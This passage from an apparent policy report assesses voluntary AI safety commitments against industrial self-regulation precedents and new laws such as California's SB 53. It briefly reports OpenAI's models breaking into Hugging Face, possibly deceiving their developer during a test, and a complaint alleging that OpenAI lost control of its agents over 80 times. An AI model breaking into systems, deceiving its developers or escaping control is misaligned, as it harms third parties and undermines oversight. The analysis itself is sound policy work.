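Competitors have adopted some practices that Anthropic promoted early, such as publishing a safety framework, which Anthropic first did in September 2023. OpenAI's model matched Anthropic's in resisting FAR.AI's prepared attacks, but Google's and SpaceXAI's models did much worse. Google and SpaceXAI recruit from the same small field as Anthropic, so if recruitment had as strong an effect as Amodei says, it should have improved their safeguards too.

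It is also hard to know what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic's example, since fear of lawsuits could explain its safeguards equally well. Still, CA23 (2026), who calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed" in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, accepts that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Promises that might make a company lose its lead have fared much worse. Companies have weakened commitments to stop development, and some of these commitments now depend on what competitors do. The game predicts this result when the penalty for shipping is too small.

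Anthropic's training delay is evidence for Amodei's view, because the company didn't wait for its rivals. Nolan reports that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. This is a large sacrifice for a company in a race, and one it can make only while it has a lead to give up. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month by the time it builds the most capable AI it thinks it can control.

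### The chemical industry's pledge

The American chemical industry tried something similar after Bhopal. In 1989, its trade association launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress and moved at its own pace. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

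King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American plants must report how much of each toxic chemical they release. The researchers weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its size and type.

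Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are therefore cautious about saying that membership made companies worse, but they found no sign that it helped. Over the same period, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could have advertised large reductions truthfully and then credited the programme for them.

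Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members can make a programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership from facts that should not directly affect a plant's later pollution, such as whether its owner belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress.

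The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, found a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

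A likely explanation is that companies suffer much more of the harm from an accident than from pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while neighbours breathe most of the pollution. A company that learns from other members how to prevent explosions therefore has a good reason to use the advice even if nobody checks.

The industry later added outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that these reforms seem to have helped. But the research he cites is from 2005, the year inspections became compulsory, so it can't have measured their effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Khanna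 and Delgado (2013) also found that members' emissions didn't fall any faster than other plants'.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The most admired example of self-regulation comes from nuclear power. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* describes how it worked around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, some from other utilities, spent two weeks inspecting each site and several more weeks preparing for the inspection and writing it up.

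INPO graded each site from 1 to 5 and kept the grades from the public. Once a year, its president read them out to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain the grade to the others immediately, and a 5 led to a shutdown. The industry's insurer charged more for sites with poor grades and would also have considered withdrawing cover from a utility that left INPO.

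INPO could also rely on a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some staff slept on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the regulator to shut the plant down. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs.

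*Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from World Nuclear News, reports the results that INPO's president gave the oil spill commission in 2010. In the 1980s, a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2010, the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns and produced about 91%. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six.

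These improvements are large, but they are weaker evidence than the chemical studies. Every utility belonged to INPO, so researchers couldn't compare members with non-members. Three Mile Island also led to closer government oversight, and reactors that run without interruption make more money. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much.

### CISA's software pledge

The closest precedent to AI companies' promises is the Secure by Design pledge, which CISA launched in May 2024 with 68 software companies. Signers promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor login and fewer default passwords. They could choose how to meet and demonstrate each goal.

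CISA adviser Jack Cable said in The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that 248 companies had signed the secure-by-design pledge after six months, but only about 15 reports showed concrete progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed ten companies in June 2025, after the deadline for the first signers. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that most signers published little or nothing. CISA says it does not enforce the pledge or verify that companies keep it.

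Some signers made useful changes. Fortinet, for example, began requiring customers to receive automatic security updates. Cable thinks the pledge helped companies improve faster, but the reports don't show whether signers improved faster than other software companies.

Cable said that CISA would leave inactive companies on the list so customers could see who had failed to report. This penalizes those companies only if customers check the list and change what they buy.

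### What made the difference?

King concludes that effective programmes need impartial checks, a process for revising the rules and a way to punish members that don't comply. INPO had strong penalties and expert inspectors, while the software pledge and the early Responsible Care programme had neither. The chemical industry's later inspections had disappointing results, which suggests that checks alone may not be enough. One possible reason is that Responsible Care's codes mostly specified procedures, whereas INPO also measured results, such as workers' exposure to radiation.

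The accident study also suggests that voluntary measures will work better against theft than against fraud, because companies have more reason to prevent harm they would suffer themselves. An AI company loses a valuable asset if a thief copies its weights, but strangers lose their savings if a customer uses its model to write scam texts.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI resembles nuclear power in one helpful way, because so few companies build the most capable models that their chief executives could meet in one room. But regulation protected utilities from much of the competition that AI companies face. A utility lost little by telling another how to prevent a shutdown, whereas an AI company may lose its lead by explaining its training methods to a rival. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that oil executives had similar worries about copying the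 Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because their companies use more varied and secret techniques.

A utility also can't run a reactor without the government's permission, and it would struggle to get insurance without belonging to INPO. An AI developer can publish a model's weights without joining any association, and people in other countries can download them. Pressure from American insurers or chief executives would have little effect on a Chinese developer.

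Harm from AI is also harder to measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required plants to report their emissions, and they warn that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies file no comparable public reports of misuse. An inspection every two years suits a reactor that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several generations of models between inspections.

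Reputation may also work differently for AI companies than for nuclear operators, who policed one another because they believed an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits and customers being able to tell careful companies from careless ones, and a joint pledge can make this harder. King and Lenox warn that an industry standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. If all six companies that signed the White House accord can say an auditor has approved their controls, a recruit has less reason to choose the most careful one.

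## Which voluntary measures have become law, and what did that change?

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish the kind of safety framework that companies first wrote voluntarily. The European Union imposes similar duties, with much larger fines. The US government has no comparable law, but in June 2026 it forced a company to take two models off the market.

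### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anyone who develops one must publish a report on it before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million (MultiState, 2025) must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, they must send the state a summary.

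The law addresses catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most misuse causes far less harm. For example, a fraudster who uses a model to empty a hundred bank accounts would be dealt with under other laws.

The biggest change is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code (2026) sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. That is little money for these companies. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. That is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

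The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. It has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers (whom the law protects) and the attorney general's suspicions.

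Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The table's sources are the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

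The first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $30 million for a model that cost $300 million in computing to train. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that even the narrower bill was weakened somewhat after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that the act closely follows SB 53 and requires published frameworks, model reports and incident reporting. Illinois followed with SB 315, the first state law to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

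### A break-in that OpenAI didn't have to report

The first serious test of SB 53 came when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, of the governor's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing in August 2026 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why the three state laws might not require a security incident to be reported. The laws define critical safety incidents identically and list four kinds. Three kinds require actual harm, such as a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

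OpenAI's models may well have deceived the company in a test it had designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it is hard to argue that the incident showed a greater risk of mass deaths.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model deceived it without an investigation, which a report is partly meant to prompt. They want companies to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, even if no harm results. They also complain that the laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary.

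The public learned about the attack because both companies disclosed it. OpenAI also let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregular behaviour weeks earlier. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. An auditor required by law might not have had to accept those terms.

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that the company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

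### What companies did differently under SB 53

Most large developers had published a framework before SB 53 took effect, so the law did little to bring these frameworks about. It may even have made them vaguer. Gallagher reports that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. She reads it as defining levels of risk without committing the company to specific safeguards at any level. The more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, and two months later Anthropic removed its promise to pause from that policy. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, but anyone can compare the two documents.

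A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing for every model and another promises testing "as appropriate". If both test for two weeks, the public gets the same protection from each, but only the first company has clearly broken its rules. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting minimum requirements for every company's rules.

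California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying". When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with a model released in February, the company replied that the wording was ambiguous. No independent body could settle the question.

In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He relied on older law, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he describes (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

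The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

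If this argument succeeds, it could do more to enforce voluntary promises than SB 53 has, because a state could sue over any misleading statement about safety, including statements about fraud or other harms too small for SB 53 to cover. But a company's lawyers may then advise it to promise less.

### The European code of practice

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

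The Act states these duties in general terms. The code of practice turns them into specific steps, and a company that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. It still has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

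The code is stricter than SB 53 about reporting incidents. Under its safety chapter, companies should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is injured. Arnold and Llerena point out that the Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement, so American officials might learn about an American company's incident from European authorities.

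The Act lets the European Commission's AI Office enforce these duties only from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. The Office can then demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

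Four months of enforcement is too short to judge the effect. Comparing signers with Meta wouldn't help much either, because Meta had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

### The June 2026 order

American developers had been letting the government test some models before release since 2024, under voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to make this more formal. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes how the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a framework through which developers could ask whether an unreleased model was covered. A developer could then give the government access up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating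 that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which are meant to keep foreigners from getting sensitive technology. Giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that runs a chat app can't easily tell which of its customers are foreign nationals, so a ban on serving them can force it to withdraw a model from everyone.

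The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a "strained fit". The department has said that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. In May 2025 it also cancelled the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Anthropic's models came back on 1 July. By then OpenAI had confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI went along with this but didn't want it to become the normal way of releasing models.

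*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result licensing in practice. No published rule requires a developer to get permission before selling an AI model, but after 12 June a developer that skipped the voluntary review had good reason to fear that the government would pull its model after launch. In late June, GPT-5.6 was "waiting for government approval" (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*).

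The order could not have achieved this alone. Just Security, a legal publication, argued in June that courts would quickly stop a mandatory scheme without a basis in existing law. But winning a lawsuit next year would do little for a company that wants to sell a model this month, especially if its rivals are a few months behind.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework completed in August as voluntary "in name only" and notes that the administration did not publish it. Under an ordinary licensing system, companies would at least know which tests they have to pass and how to appeal. The James Madison Institute warns that a government that can block a product can also demand concessions unrelated to safety. The government's separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models makes this worry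 hard to dismiss.

Of all these rules, the federal actions changed companies' behaviour most visibly. Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview in April, but in June the government had a say in who got GPT-5.6 first. Anthropic also redeployed Fable 5 with a stricter classifier, although it might have done so anyway after Amazon's researchers got past the old one. Nobody has shown that the 19 days without the models prevented any attacks, and defenders lost access too.

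### The Grok images

California used existing law, rather than a special AI statute, to respond to the sexualised images that Grok produced in the winter of 2025–26. In January, Bonta's office sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter and opened an investigation into sexual images made without consent. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reports that regulators in other countries were also investigating, and that Bonta was setting up a programme to hold AI companies accountable.

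SB 53 had just taken effect, but it was of little use here because millions of humiliating pictures don't meet its threshold of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Laws on sexual images fit the harm much better, and officials can enforce them without knowing anything about the company's safety framework. But officials used them only after the pictures had spread. X restricted the feature the same month, but users, advertisers and several governments were all objecting at once, so it is hard to say how much the threat of legal action contributed.

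### Tested standards, or rules the companies wrote for themselves?

Supporters of voluntary measures can point out that the new laws closely follow these measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in state laws and bills. Hardly anyone had written such a framework in 2023, but legislators had a dozen to read by the time they required them. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of fixed technical measures, which leaves companies room to experiment. That room matters because a classifier design can be out of date within a year.

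But companies had only shown that they could write frameworks, not that the frameworks prevented harm. Ziosi presents SB 53 partly as a way to collect the missing evidence, with companies designing their own precautions and disclosing what they find, and the state checking their claims. California has barely begun that checking. Its first anonymised summaries of incident reports are due in 2027, and they will be short if events like the Hugging Face attack don't count as incidents.

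Critics say that relying on companies delayed regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by about two years. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and two members of Congress who opposed the bill said they had no regrets. The veto is also poor evidence that voluntary promises caused the delay. Opponents called the risks hypothetical and warned about harm to the industry, and they could have said the same if no company had promised anything.

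The complaint that companies write their own rules is much better supported, since SB 53 requires them to. Audits like those in Illinois will help only if those rules are demanding enough. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework requires so little. She compares this with American accounting, where a non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards and companies must follow them.

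Voluntary action can still be a useful trial for such standards. Amodei proposes a federal law covering risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators before any law requires it. Legislators will be able to judge whether to require evaluators everywhere if Anthropic publishes what they cost and what they find, and if the evaluators themselves report what Anthropic didn't let them see.
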